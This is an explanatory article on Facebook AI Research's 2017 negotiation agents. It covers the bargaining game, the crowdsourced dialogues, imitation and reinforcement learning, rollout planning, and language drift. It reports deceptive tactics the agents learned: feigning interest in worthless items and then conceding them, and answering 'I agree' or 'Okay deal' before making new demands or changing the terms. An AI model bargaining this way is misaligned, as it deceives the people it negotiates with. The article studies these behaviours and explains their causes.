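# Facebook's 2017 negotiation agents: training, drift from English, and feigned interest

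## The bargaining game and the human dialogues

Facebook's negotiation agents were computer programs that bargained in written English over a small pool of books, hats and balls. Researchers at Facebook AI Research (FAIR) and the Georgia Institute of Technology built them in 2017 to test whether a neural network could learn to negotiate from examples of people doing it, and whether it could then improve by trying to score points instead of copying people. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) found in *Deal or No Deal?* that it could do both. People mostly remember the study for two other findings. The agents' messages drifted away from English when both sides of a conversation learned at once, and some agents asked for items worth nothing to them and later gave these up as if making a concession.

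Mike Lewis, Denis Yarats and Yann Dauphin worked at FAIR, while the paper's other two authors, Devi Parikh and Dhruv Batra, belonged to both institutions. Facebook announced the work and released the code on 14 June 2017, the same day AFP published *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017). The paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv that month and in September in the proceedings of EMNLP, a natural language processing conference held that year in Copenhagen.

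Negotiation suited the researchers' purpose because it takes both language and reasoning, yet success is easy to measure if the bargainers play for points. It is also only partly a contest, since the two sides want different things but both lose if they fail to agree.

### The rules

The game is a small case of multi-issue bargaining, in which two parties settle several questions in a single agreement and each knows only its own payoffs. *Negotiation as a Challenge Problem for Virtual Humans*, by Gratch, DeVault and colleagues, called this task a de facto standard for teaching and research on negotiation. FAIR adapted its version from the game in *Toward Natural Turn-Taking in a Virtual Human Negotiation Agent* (DeVault, Mell and Gratch, 2015), in which players divided paintings, lamps and records from a storage locker.

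In FAIR's game, both players see the same pool of five to seven items, made up of books, hats and balls. Each player also has a private value function, which lists how many points each item is worth to that player. The players take turns either sending a message in ordinary English or declaring that they have a deal. Each player then separately records the split they believe they agreed on. If the records match, each player scores the value of the items they receive. Otherwise both score zero, which can happen when one player answers an ambiguous offer with a vague "ok".

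After ten turns the players may also give up, which again scores zero for both. In its announcement, Facebook wrote that failing to agree "after 10 rounds of dialog" earns nothing, which makes the tenth round sound like a deadline. In the paper, it is when players gain the option to quit. Before then, a player can threaten to walk away but cannot do it.

A random generator draws the value functions under three constraints:

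- The whole pool is worth exactly 10 points to each player.
- Every item is worth something to at least one player.
- Some items are worth something to both.

Because the total is fixed, scores can be compared across pools. A player who scores 7 has always won 70% of the points available to them. The two players cannot both score 10, because each would need every item they value, and at least one item has value to both.

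The rule against items that nobody wants has a less obvious effect. If the balls are worth zero to one player, they must be worth something to the other. Handing them over costs the first player nothing and always helps the second. A player who knows the rules and sees a zero on their own list has therefore learned something about the list they cannot see. (The same arrangement is what makes feigned interest possible, since an item that costs nothing to give up can still look like a sacrifice.)

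The players' interests conflict most when their two lists are identical, because every split then adds up to 10 points and one player's gain is the other's loss. When the lists differ, the right split can bring the combined score above 10, though never to 20.

### One deal, worked through

Lewis and colleagues printed a sample dialogue between a person and their strongest agent. The pool held three books, three hats and one ball. For the person, a book was worth 2 points, a hat 1 and the ball 1. For the agent, a book was worth 1, a hat 2 and the ball 1. The whole pool was worth 10 points to each side, as the game required (6 + 3 + 1 for the person and 3 + 6 + 1 for the agent).

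The person began by asking for the books and the hats, and the agent claimed the same items. The person then insisted on the books and at least one other object, and the agent offered one book and the ball. The person proposed to take all the books and leave the rest, and the agent accepted. The person scored 3 × 2 = 6 for the books, and the agent scored 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 for the three hats and the ball.

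This deal is Pareto optimal, which means that no other split would give one side more without giving the other side less. The combined score is highest when each item goes to whoever values it more. The books then yield 6 points, the hats 6 and the ball 1, for a total of 13. This deal already reaches that total, so raising one side's score must lower the other's.

Giving the person the ball along with the books would also have been Pareto optimal, with 7 points for the person and 6 for the agent. The splits discussed earlier in the negotiation were worse, as the table shows. In the table, anything one side did not claim is counted as going to the other.

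| Split | Person | Agent | Pareto optimal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person's opening request: books and hats to the person | 9 | 1 | No: trading one hat for the ball gives 9 and 2 |
| Agent's opening claim: books and hats to the agent | 1 | 9 | No: trading one book for the ball gives 2 and 9 |
| Agent's offer: one book and the ball to the person | 3 | 8 | No: trading the ball for a second book gives 4 and 8 |
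| The deal: books to the person, hats and ball to the agent | 6 | 7 | Yes |
| Alternative: books and ball to the person, hats to the agent | 7 | 6 | Yes |

The final deal gave the agent one point less than its offer would have, and the person three points more. Gains like that make talking worthwhile in this game, and neither side can find them by looking only at its own list.

Pareto optimality does not measure fairness, however. This pool allows 32 different splits, and eight of them are Pareto optimal. Two of the eight give everything to one side and leave the other with zero, no better than having no deal at all. The measure detects wasted value, so a negotiator can do badly in a deal that still counts as Pareto optimal. The study therefore reports it alongside the scores.

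### What people did with the game

Lewis and colleagues collected training dialogues for the agents by recruiting people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They accepted only workers in the United States with at least 5,000 earlier tasks and a 95% approval rating. Pairs of workers played the game by typing to each other, producing 5,808 dialogues on 2,236 scenarios, each consisting of one pool and its two value functions.

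Workers earned 15 cents per dialogue, plus a 5-cent bonus for a maximal score. The on-screen instructions were to try hard to get as many points as possible, but pay did not rise with each point. If "maximal" means 10 points, a worker who scored 6 earned the same as one who scored 0. The human figures are probably better read as a record of how people play a short, low-stakes game than as a measure of how well they could bargain if each point paid.

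| Human dialogues | |
| --- | --- |
| Average turns per dialogue | 6.6 |
| Average words per turn | 7.6 |
| Dialogues ending in agreement | 80.1% |
| Average score (out of 10) | 6.0 |
| Pareto optimal deals | 76.9% |

The conversations were only about 50 words long. One in five failed, either because the players gave up or because they recorded different deals; the paper has no separate figures for the two. Nearly a quarter of the deals that players did reach were not Pareto-optimal, meaning one side could have scored more without lowering the other's score. About 62% of all the conversations therefore ended in a Pareto-optimal deal.

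The average of 6.0 is harder to interpret because Lewis and colleagues do not specify whether it counts failed talks as zeros. If it does, people who reached a deal averaged about 7.5, which would fit the study's later tests, where people who reached deals with the agents averaged between 7.1 and 7.6. This is an inference, but whether failed talks count as zeros matters when comparing the 6.0 with an agent's score.

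Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and AI models, shows one of the dialogues with both players' values. The pool held three books, one hat and two balls. The first player valued the hat at 8 points, each ball at 1 and the books at nothing. The second valued the hat at 3, each ball at 2 and each book at 1. The second player demanded the hat and both balls, worth 7 points to them, which would have left the first player with only the books and no points. The first player held out for the hat and offered everything else. They agreed on that split within a few lines, so the first player scored 8 and the second still scored 7, from the books and the balls.

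Before training, Lewis and colleagues set aside 252 of the scenarios, with their 526 dialogues, as a test set. They held out whole scenarios so that an agent would face combinations of items and values absent from its training data. Memorising which deals went with which pools would therefore help it little.

The Hugging Face listing of the released data has 10,095 training examples, 1,087 for validation (tuning during development) and 1,052 for testing. Each example is one player's view of a dialogue, so each dialogue should give two. The test set has exactly two examples for each of its 526 dialogues. But the total, 12,234, is about 5% more than twice the 5,808 dialogues in the dataset, and neither the listing nor the paper explains the difference. It is too small to change how one reads the results.

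### From hand-made moves to plain text

Programs that negotiate existed before 2017, but most of them avoided language. Gratch and colleagues wrote in 2015 that automated negotiators communicated only through formal representations of offers, and usually had to exchange offers covering every issue at once. Formal offers were attractive because each has exactly one meaning and a program can compute its value immediately. With a sentence like "I really need the books", the program first has to work out what, if anything, the speaker is proposing. In 2014, Rosenfeld, Zuckerman and colleagues noted in *NegoChat* that existing agents did well against people in specific settings but lacked the language processing that real-world interactions require.

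The systems that did handle language translated each message into a hand-made logical form designed for the particular game, then chose the next move from a set of such forms. In the project by DeVault and colleagues, a proposal that the speaker take two records and the listener two lamps became the code "DIV S: R2 U: L2". To cover a game with six items on the table, the team prepared 11,203 of these symbolic frames and 11,487 utterances to express them. Two human operators still chose what the system's animated negotiator would say and do, although the pilot was meant to study the timing of speech, not to automate the bargaining.

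FAIR dropped symbolic labels, so nobody had to mark a message as an offer or a refusal. It trained its agents end-to-end, meaning that a single system learned the whole path from input to output, using the items and their values, the raw words of the dialogue and the final split. Data was cheap to collect because crowd workers only had to play the game. Facebook argued that the method would also be easy to carry over to other tasks, though the study tested it only on this game.

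Lewis and colleagues granted that annotated states separate the reasoning from the language more cleanly than end-to-end training does. In a symbolic system, a researcher can look up which move the program chose before it put the move into words. An end-to-end agent has no such record, so a researcher has to infer whether a message was a sincere request or a bluff from the words, the item values and the way the agent learned.

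The agents learned in two ways, starting with imitation learning. In this stage, the network processes human dialogues and adjusts its parameters until it predicts well what a person with those items and values would write next. Training does not use the score, so the network learns from people's foolish concessions as well as their shrewd ones. Lewis and colleagues found that agents trained only in this way wrote fluent English but were too willing to compromise.

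Reinforcement learning instead trains the agent on the outcome of the game. The agent plays to the end and collects its points, and the training procedure then makes the agent's choices more likely if the score was good and less likely if it was poor. Because nobody supplies the right message, the agent can arrive at tactics that are rare in the human dialogues, or missing from them, as long as they raise its score. The score counts only items, so good English and honesty earn points only if they help the agent get a better deal.

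## Training by imitation, then by reinforcement learning

The first stage of training produced the imitation model, which predicts both the next message and the deal a player records at the end. Reinforcement learning then adjusted a copy of this model. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) had already trained chatbots in the same order. They used reinforcement learning on dialogues simulated between two virtual agents because models that predict one message at a time do not account for how that message will affect the rest of the conversation. Their chatbots had no task to complete, whereas the bargaining game ends in a score.

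### One dialogue, two training examples

The two training examples that FAIR made from each dialogue have the same words but different goals and different markers for who is speaking.

The documentation for *end-to-end-negotiator*, the code Facebook AI Research released with the paper, includes one such pair. The pool held one book, four hats and one ball. The second player asked for the four hats and offered the rest to the first player, who accepted at once.

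| | First player's example | Second player's example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goals: count and value of books, hats, balls | 1, 4; 4, 1; 1, 2 | 1, 0; 4, 2; 1, 2 |
| Request for the hats | Marked as the partner's | Marked as the player's own |
| Acceptance | Marked as the player's own | Marked as the partner's |
| Deal: own books, hats, balls; then the partner's | 1, 0, 1; 0, 4, 0 | 0, 4, 0; 1, 0, 1 |

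The goals and the deal are each represented as six integers. The first player got the book and the ball, worth 4 + 2 = 6 points, and the second got four hats, worth 8 in total. The network does not have to predict either score.

FAIR represented each conversation as one sequence of tokens, which were words, punctuation marks and a few special markers. The markers showed whose turn was beginning, where a turn ended, and when a player had declared a deal. FAIR replaced any token that occurred fewer than 20 times with a single placeholder for unknown words, which kept the agents' vocabulary small.

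### Four small recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time. It keeps a fixed-length list of numbers, its hidden state, and computes a new state from the old one and the next item. The state after the tenth word therefore depends on all ten words. In the simplest version, each step rewrites the whole state and early words tend to fade. FAIR used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which compute a gate between 0 and 1 for each number in the state:

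$$h_t = z_t\,h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t)\,\tilde{h}_t$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the old value, $\tilde{h}_t$ is a proposed new one and $z_t$ is the gate. A gate close to 1 leaves the old value almost unchanged. Training determines how the gates respond to each word, so a request for the hats in the first message can still affect the state several turns later.

The agent contains four GRUs. One condenses the six goal integers into a vector of 64 numbers, $h^g$. A second, with a state of 128 numbers, reads the conversation. It takes in $h^g$ along with each new token, so the player's values are available for every word prediction. Lewis and colleagues repeated the goals at every step to help the model learn how values and language depend on each other.

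To predict the next token, the network compares its state with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The same stored vectors represent the words when the network reads them. (The printed equation multiplies the state directly by these vectors, which would need them to be the same length. The paper gives 128 numbers for the state and 256 for the word vectors, so the working network must include a conversion that the equation leaves out.)

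The network learns to predict the words of both speakers, using the same parameters for reading and writing. When it predicts the partner's words, it has access only to its own player's goals, as a human player would. Because it predicts both speakers' words, a trained network can continue a conversation from both sides, an ability FAIR later used for planning.

Everything the agent has computed about the bargain has to pass through the same 128 numbers that determine its next word. Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, described the linguistic and strategic sides of such models as "entangled", so training that changes the strategy can also change the language.

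The remaining two GRUs are used to predict what the players agreed. They process the finished conversation in opposite directions, so their combined state at each word reflects the text on both sides of it. An attention mechanism then takes a weighted average of these states, so that words that fix the deal, such as "4 hats", can count for more than the pleasantries around them. Six classifiers, one for each number in the deal, use that average and the player's goals to assign a probability to each possible count.

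### The loss

Supervised training, which means training on examples with known answers, adjusts all these parts together to reduce a single quantity, the loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{words}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{deal}}$$

For a single training example, the two parts are

$$L_{\text{words}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, g)$$

$$L_{\text{deal}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{6} \log p_\theta(o_j \mid x, g)$$

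Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $g$ for the goals, $x$ for the whole conversation, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before it and $o_j$ for one of the six numbers in the deal. Training adds up the loss over all the examples. The first part penalises the network for giving a low probability to the word the person wrote. The penalty is 0.69 if that word had a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if it had a probability of 0.05. The second part applies the same penalty to the recorded deal, multiplied by $\alpha = 0.5$.

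A dialogue has about 50 words and only six deal numbers, so most of the training loss comes from predicting the words. When the two people in a dialogue recorded different deals, FAIR did not train the network to predict either record.

FAIR ran this training for 30 passes through the data, in batches of 16 examples, and kept the version that best predicted the validation dialogues. It then continued training, dividing the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) by five after every pass.

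### Writing a message and recording the deal

To write a message, the agent draws a word at random according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the conversation and repeats until it draws the end-of-turn marker. It then reads the partner's reply and starts again.

FAIR made these draws less random by doubling the logits before the softmax, a setting usually called a temperature of 0.5. This squares the probabilities and rescales them, so a word that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely.

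The final deal needs a different procedure because the six classifiers predict their numbers independently, so their most probable answers may not add up to the items available. Suppose the pool holds three hats. The classifier for the agent's own hats gives "two" a probability of 0.6 and "one" 0.3, while the classifier for the partner's hats gives "two" 0.5 and "one" 0.4. Taking the most probable answer from each would allocate four hats, one more than the pool holds.

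The agent avoids this by considering only feasible splits, in which every item goes to exactly one player. It multiplies the six probabilities for each feasible split and picks the highest product:

$$o^* = \underset{o \in O}{\operatorname{argmax}} \prod_{j=1}^{6} p_\theta(o_j \mid x, g)$$

In the example, giving the agent two hats and the partner one yields 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The reverse yields 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the agent records two hats for itself. A pool of seven items allows at most 36 splits, and checking them all takes almost no time.

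This restriction makes each record possible, but it cannot make the two agents' records match.

### Why imitation makes a soft negotiator

The imitation model was fluent partly because it reused messages people had written. When two copies talked to each other, 76% of their messages appeared word for word in the training data. Lewis summed up the model's weakness as a negotiator as "agrees too easily" in *Deal of No Deal?*, the slides for a talk on the study. In his examples, the model accepted two hats, then one hat, and finally agreed to let its partner take everything.

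The loss doesn't discourage this. If people often reply to an offer with "deal", then "deal" is a good prediction, whatever the offer was worth. The network receives the player's values and can use them to predict when people refuse, but this lowers the loss only as far as the values help predict the text. The wording of the last message is often a much easier clue.

Acceptance also has an advantage that has little to do with bargaining. Lewis and colleagues noted that there are fewer ways to agree than to make another offer, so an acceptance often gets a higher probability than any single counter-offer. The temperature setting probably made this worse. Suppose 40% of people would write "deal" and 10% would make each of six different counter-offers. Squaring these probabilities gives 0.16 for the acceptance and 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 for all the counter-offers together. The model would then accept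 73% of the time, although people accept 40% of the time. The real calculation works word by word, and counter-offers that begin with the same word would lose less probability, so the example shows only the direction of the effect.

The results from pairs of imitation models fit this account:

| | Two people | Two imitation models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogues ending in agreement | 80.1% | 87.9% |
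| Pareto optimal deals | 76.9% | 49.6% |

The models agreed more often than people did, but half of their deals wasted value. When they reached a deal, each side averaged 6.2 points, compared with perhaps 7.5 for people, if the human average of 6.0 includes failed talks. Agreeing so easily did not help the partner much either, because two negotiators who accept the first reasonable-sounding proposal seldom find out which items they should trade.

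### Learning from the score

For the second stage, FAIR started with two copies of the imitation model and trained only one, keeping the other's parameters fixed. The released code calls the learner Alice and its fixed partner Bob. The two played each game to the end, and the learner then received its score. Lewis and colleagues called this self-play.

Scores are harder to learn from than human text. With human text, the network can compare its prediction with the word a person wrote. A score arrives only after the conversation, with no indication of which words led to it. The score also comes from the rules of the game, so a tiny change to the network's parameters changes the probability of each possible conversation rather than raising a score from 8 to 8.01.

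REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, makes use of this. Let $\tau$ be a complete conversation, $P_\theta(\tau)$ its probability and $r(\tau)$ the learner's score. The learner's expected score is the sum of $P_\theta(\tau)\,r(\tau)$ over all possible conversations. To raise it, the training procedure needs the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change of parameters increases the expected score fastest. Since $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$, the gradient is

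$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, r(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau) \,\big]$$

The gradient is now an average over conversations, so the procedure can estimate it by running some conversations. The logarithm also splits the probability of a conversation into a sum with one term per word. The terms for the partner's words drop out because a frozen partner's probabilities do not depend on the learner's parameters, which leaves only the terms for the learner's own words, each multiplied by the score. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a teaching page on policy optimization, takes the same step for any environment that does not depend on the parameters being trained.

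FAIR updated the learner after every conversation and made two changes to the basic method. The first was to subtract a running average of past scores, $\mu$, from each score. Scores in this game are never negative, so without the subtraction even a poor deal worth 2 points would make the words that led to it more likely. With the subtraction, a below-average score makes those words less likely. Subtracting a constant leaves the average direction of the updates unchanged and makes individual updates less erratic.

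The second change was a discount factor, $\gamma = 0.95$, that gives more credit to words near the end. For a conversation of length $T$, the credit for the learner's word at position $t$ is

$$R(x_t) = \gamma^{\,T-t}\,(r - \mu)$$

Suppose the learner scores 8, which is 2.5 points above its average so far of 5.5. A word ten tokens before the end gets a credit of 0.95¹⁰ × 2.5, or about 1.5. The update makes that word more likely in the same situation, in proportion to its credit. The table gives the credit at other distances and for other scores.

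| Tokens before the end | Discount | Credit if the score is 8 | Credit if the score is 3 | Credit if the talks fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.50 | −2.50 | −5.50 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 1.50 | −1.50 | −3.29 |
| 25 | 0.28 | 0.69 | −0.69 | −1.53 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.19 | −0.19 | −0.42 |

The credit halves every 13 or 14 tokens, which is less than two average turns in the human dialogues. In a 50-word conversation, the opening request gets roughly a thirteenth as much credit as the closing words, even though it may have shaped the whole deal. The learner therefore got a stronger training signal about when to accept a deal than about how to open the negotiation.

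The printed version of this equation has an extra summation, most likely a slip, over all of the learner's words in front of the discounted score. Taken literally, it gives every word in a conversation the same total, so the discount no longer favours late words. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the discount does favour late words, and the summation appears again in their formula for the gradient, where it makes sense.

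### Human text during reinforcement learning

If a conversation earns 8 points, REINFORCE makes every word the learner produced in it more likely, including any that were irrelevant or ungrammatical. Over many conversations, the effects on irrelevant words should roughly cancel out, since those words occur in bad deals as well as good ones. But the learner could still drift towards any wording that happened to go with good results.

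FAIR used two safeguards against drift from human language. First, it froze the learner's partner, after finding that updating both agents caused such drift. The partner had learned only from human dialogues and could not adapt, so the learner had to win points with messages that influenced a model of human bargainers. Second, FAIR continued the imitation training, making one supervised update on a batch of 16 examples from the human data after every four reinforcement learning updates.

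The learner had 4,086 simulated conversations. At one update per conversation, that implies about 1,020 supervised updates on about 16,300 human examples, or about one and a half passes through the training set. During this stage, the learner trained on four human examples for each of its own conversations.

The balance also depends on the learning rates, which in the paper are 0.1 for reinforcement learning and 0.5 for the supervised updates. FAIR capped the size of the gradient at 1.0 for both. At the cap, four reinforcement steps move the parameters by about 0.4 in total and the supervised step that follows moves them by 0.5, so the two pressures could be about equal. The training command that FAIR published with the code has the same discount and four-to-one schedule, but a reinforcement learning rate of 0.2, which would tip the balance towards the score. Neither source explains the difference.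 It may matter, because Lewis described the reinforcement learning as "sensitive to hyperparameters", the settings that researchers choose before training. The published command therefore probably won't reproduce the paper's agent exactly.

### What happened to the wording

Lewis and colleagues measured the learner's perplexity on human-written messages to check how far it had moved from human usage. Perplexity is the exponential of the average penalty per token. A value of 5 means that the network's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among five equally likely words.

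| | Imitation model | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity, validation dialogues | 5.62 | 6.03 |
| Perplexity, test dialogues | 5.47 | 5.86 |
| Average rank of the human message, out of 2,083 | 521.8 | 517.6 |

On the test dialogues, perplexity rose by about 7%, meaning that the typical probability of the word a person actually used fell from 18.3% to 17.1%. This drop compounds across the words in a message, so a human message of average length became about 1.7 times less probable.

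Lewis and colleagues warned against treating this rise in perplexity as a decline in the quality of the English, because it may also reflect different decisions about what to say. For example, if a person accepted an offer of one hat by writing "ok deal", a model that bargains harder would assign that reply a low probability. Its perplexity would rise even if it went on to refuse the offer in perfect English. Perplexity cannot separate the two explanations because it measures only how well the model predicts people's messages, not how well the model writes its own.

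The ranks in the last row support the cautious reading. To calculate them, Lewis and colleagues compared complete messages, drawn from the 2,083 different ones that people had sent in the test dialogues. A lower rank means the model placed the human message nearer the top. Reinforcement learning improved the average rank by less than 1%, which is too little to count as progress but shows no sign of damage. By both measures, an agent trained with the two safeguards still predicted human messages nearly as well as before.

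### The result against the imitation model

FAIR then tested the learner against the imitation model on the scenarios it had held out from training.

| Against the imitation model | Imitation model | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own score, all dialogues | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Opponent's score, all dialogues | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| Own score, agreed deals | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| Opponent's score, agreed deals | 6.2 | 4.7 |
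| Dialogues ending in agreement | 87.9% | 89.9% |
| Pareto optimal deals | 49.6% | 58.6% |

The agent trained by reinforcement learning scored 7.1 points to the imitation model's 4.2, whereas two copies of the imitation model had scored almost the same against each other. The agreement rate also rose slightly.

Most of the learner's gain came from its opponent's share. The learner scored 1.7 points more than the imitation model had in the same position, and its opponent scored 1.3 points less. In agreed deals, the combined score rose only from 12.4 to 12.6. The proportion of Pareto optimal deals rose by more than this small increase would suggest, but lopsided deals can also be Pareto optimal, so the learner may have raised the proportion partly by taking more for itself.

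The test also favoured the learner because, although the pools and values were new, the opponent was the same imitation model it had practised against for 4,086 conversations. The learner could exploit any weakness specific to that model, which was known to give in easily. Lewis and colleagues observed that rephrasing the same demand every turn worked better on the imitation model than on people. The 7.1 is therefore good evidence that the training raised the score it was meant to raise, but much weaker evidence of general bargaining skill.

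A sample conversation in the code's documentation shows how such a win could happen. The pool held three books, one hat and one ball. Each book was worth 1 point to both agents. The hat was worth 5 points to the learner and 1 to the imitation model, and the ball was worth 2 to the learner and 6 to the imitation model. Both began by asking for the hat and the ball. The learner then offered the ball and one book, which would have given each side 7 points. The imitation model replied that it could not make a deal without the ball, although the learner had just offered it. The learner then asked again for both the hat and the ball, and the imitation model accepted.

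The learner scored 7, and the imitation model scored 3 for the books. The earlier offer would also have given the learner 7 points, with 4 more for its partner. The training rewarded only the learner's own score, so it did not favor that deal.

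## Planning by simulating the rest of the conversation

FAIR's second method changed how the agent chose among possible messages and, unlike reinforcement learning, did not alter the network. Before each turn, the agent drafted several messages, simulated the rest of the conversation after each one, and sent the draft that earned the most points on average. Lewis and colleagues called these simulations dialogue rollouts. They named the system ROLLOUTS when it used the imitation model and RL+ROLLOUTS when it used the model trained by reinforcement learning.

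Planning was meant to correct the imitation model's tendency to accept offers too readily. There are fewer ways to word an acceptance than a counter-offer, so an acceptance is often the most likely single message even when it is a bad move. In an example from Lewis's talk, the partner offers the agent one book and claims everything else. Accepting, the most likely human reply, gets the agent 2 points regardless of what is said afterwards. Demanding all three hats gets it 9 points in a simulation where the partner agrees and 6 in one where the partner offers two hats, an average of 7.5.

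### The rollout algorithm

The agent goes through five steps for each message:

1. It samples ten candidate messages from its network, drawing words until it reaches the end of the turn.
2. It continues the conversation from each candidate until one speaker declares a deal, drawing both speakers' words from the network. It does this five times per candidate.
3. It predicts the deal from each finished conversation, using the same procedure as at the end of a real one.
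4. It multiplies the points it would get from that deal by the probability the network gives to the deal.
5. It averages the five results for each candidate and sends the candidate with the highest average.

Each message therefore takes 50 simulated conversations. Lewis and colleagues defined the value of a candidate as an expected score (equation 16 in their paper, in simpler notation here):

$$R(u) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\, r(o)\; p_\theta(o \mid h, u, y) \,\big]$$

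The agent then sends the candidate with the highest value (equation 17):

$$u^* = \underset{u \in U}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; R(u)$$

The terms are as follows:

- $u$ is the candidate message, and $h$ is the conversation before it.
- $y$ is the simulated remainder, up to the declaration of a deal.
- $o$ is the predicted deal, and $r(o)$ is the number of points it gives the agent.
- $p_\theta(o \mid h, u, y)$ is the probability the network gives to that deal after the whole conversation.
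- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible continuations, which the agent estimates from five.
- $U$ is the set of ten candidates, and $u^*$ is the message the agent sends.

(As printed in the paper, equation 16 suggests that the agent also draws the deal at random. In the paper's step-by-step algorithm, it takes the most probable feasible deal instead.)

The probability term is needed because both players score zero if they record different deals, so a vague ending lowers a conversation's value. For example, a 10-point deal with a probability of 0.5 counts as 5, less than a clear 6-point deal at 0.95, which counts as 5.7. The agent cannot observe the chance that its partner will record the same deal, so it uses only its own network's confidence in interpreting the conversation as a substitute.

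The agent knows its own values, so it doesn't have to guess the points. Most conversations outside a game have no such score. *Towards a Progression-Aware Autonomous Dialogue Agent* (2022) noted that researchers had tried this kind of planning only on tasks where success is explicitly measurable, and proposed using a learned estimate of how likely a conversation was to reach its goal. *Context-Aware Language Modeling for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) adopted the 2017 sampling procedure but ranked the simulated conversations by an estimated reward.

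### An invented example

Suppose the pool holds one book, two hats and three balls. The book is worth 4 points to the agent, each hat 3 and the balls nothing. The partner offers the agent both hats and asks for everything else. One of the agent's candidate replies is to accept, which would give it 6 points. Another is to ask for the book as well and offer the partner the three balls, which would give the agent all 10 points.

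After the acceptance, all five simulations end in the 6-point deal, to which the network assigns a probability of 0.95. After the counter-offer, the simulated partner agrees in three simulations. In the fourth, the two sides return to the original offer, and in the fifth, the agent ends up with only the balls. The network assigns each of these deals a probability of 0.9.

| Simulation | Accept: points × probability | Counter-offer: points × probability |
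| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 × 0.95 = 5.7 | 10 × 0.9 = 9.0 |
| 2 | 6 × 0.95 = 5.7 | 10 × 0.9 = 9.0 |
| 3 | 6 × 0.95 = 5.7 | 10 × 0.9 = 9.0 |
| 4 | 6 × 0.95 = 5.7 | 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 |
| 5 | 6 × 0.95 = 5.7 | 0 × 0.9 = 0.0 |
| Average | 5.7 | 6.48 |

The agent makes the counter-offer even if the network would have accepted nine times out of ten without the simulations, because the comparison doesn't include the probability the network assigned to each candidate.

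Five simulations give only a rough estimate, though. If one of the three 10-point endings had been another zero, the counter-offer would have averaged 4.68 and the agent would have accepted. Picking the highest of ten rough estimates also favours candidates with lucky simulations.

### Where the candidates come from

The agent can send only messages that its network generates. If a clever message has a 1% chance of coming up in each draw, it appears among ten candidates about 10% of the time. Facebook said the researchers started from a small set of candidates for efficiency, because language allows far more possible moves than the games where similar planning had worked.

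The ten candidates may also mean much the same thing. Yarats and Lewis pointed out that differently worded messages often express the same intent, so choosing between them barely affects the outcome. Their later model chose what to propose before choosing the words, so they could require each candidate to start from a different plan. Compared with the 2017 way of sampling candidates, this raised the average score from 7.81 to 8.41 against an opponent that did not plan, and from 6.57 to 7.36 against one that planned in the 2017 way. The original agents therefore probably lost points because their candidates were too similar.

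### Who speaks for the partner

During a simulation, the same network writes both sides of the conversation, but it is given only the agent's own values. It predicts the partner's messages from what the partner has already written and from patterns in the human dialogues. A partner who has asked for the hats twice will probably ask again. The agent's own values also give some information about the partner's, since every item is worth something to at least one side.

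The result is a kind of composite of the people who might be on the other side. In one simulation the partner may hold out for the hats, and in the next give them away. Averaging over such different partners is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, but the algorithm has no separate step for working out what this particular partner values. The plan is only as good as the network's guess about how the other speaker will respond. (Whether that amounts to modelling another's beliefs is a question for the later discussion of deception.)

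*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) prompts a modern language model to reason from the conversation history about how to simulate its particular opponent authentically, and then to play out the whole negotiation after each candidate message, writing both sides' lines. The 2017 network also had the history, but it could infer things about its partner only implicitly, through its next-word predictions.

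The imitation model accepted deals too readily, and it probably did the same when it wrote the partner's lines in the planning simulations. The temperature setting would have added to this if FAIR also used it there. A simulated partner that accepts too readily makes the planner overestimate how well a hard demand will work.

The simulated agent was also too soft. After the candidate message, its later turns came straight from the network without planning, whereas the real agent would plan at every turn. The simulations could therefore underestimate how well the agent would do in a long negotiation. This may be one reason reinforcement learning and rollouts worked well together, since a network already trained to bargain hard simulated the agent's later moves more realistically.

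Lewis and colleagues also noted that people often preferred to walk away with nothing rather than give in to an uncompromising opponent, which the simulated partner did not capture well. One possible reason is that the deal predictor, as the paper describes it, considers only complete splits of the items, so no simulated outcome represents a failed negotiation. If the working code followed that description, the agent would credit itself with some deal even after the simulated partner had refused to continue, and only a low probability for that deal would reduce the credit.

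### Agreeing, then asking for more

RL+ROLLOUTS had a habit of starting a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a new demand, which frustrated its human partners.

Lewis and colleagues suggested why the agent gives high scores to messages that say "I agree" but attach a demand. In the human dialogues, messages that begin with "I agree" tend to come at the end, and the partner rarely replies with more bargaining. The simulated partner therefore tends to go along with such a message, so the attached demand appears to have a good chance of success.

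The network learned from people who wrote "I agree" because they had already agreed, so the words reflected the end of the bargaining rather than causing it. The rollout algorithm treats the words as if they caused the partner to stop bargaining. A network that only imitates people is less likely to make this mistake, because people seldom follow "I agree" with a new demand. Planning makes it more likely, because the agent picks the candidate message with the best predicted ending, even if that prediction is wrong.

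Yarats and Lewis found evidence that planning was responsible when they looked for a similar pattern, in which an agent appears to restate a deal while changing its terms. For example, one side offers two hats and the other replies "Okay deal, so I get 3 hats". Only models using rollouts did this. It worked against the researchers' other models, which had learned the same faulty association from the same human dialogues, but the researchers expected it to frustrate people.

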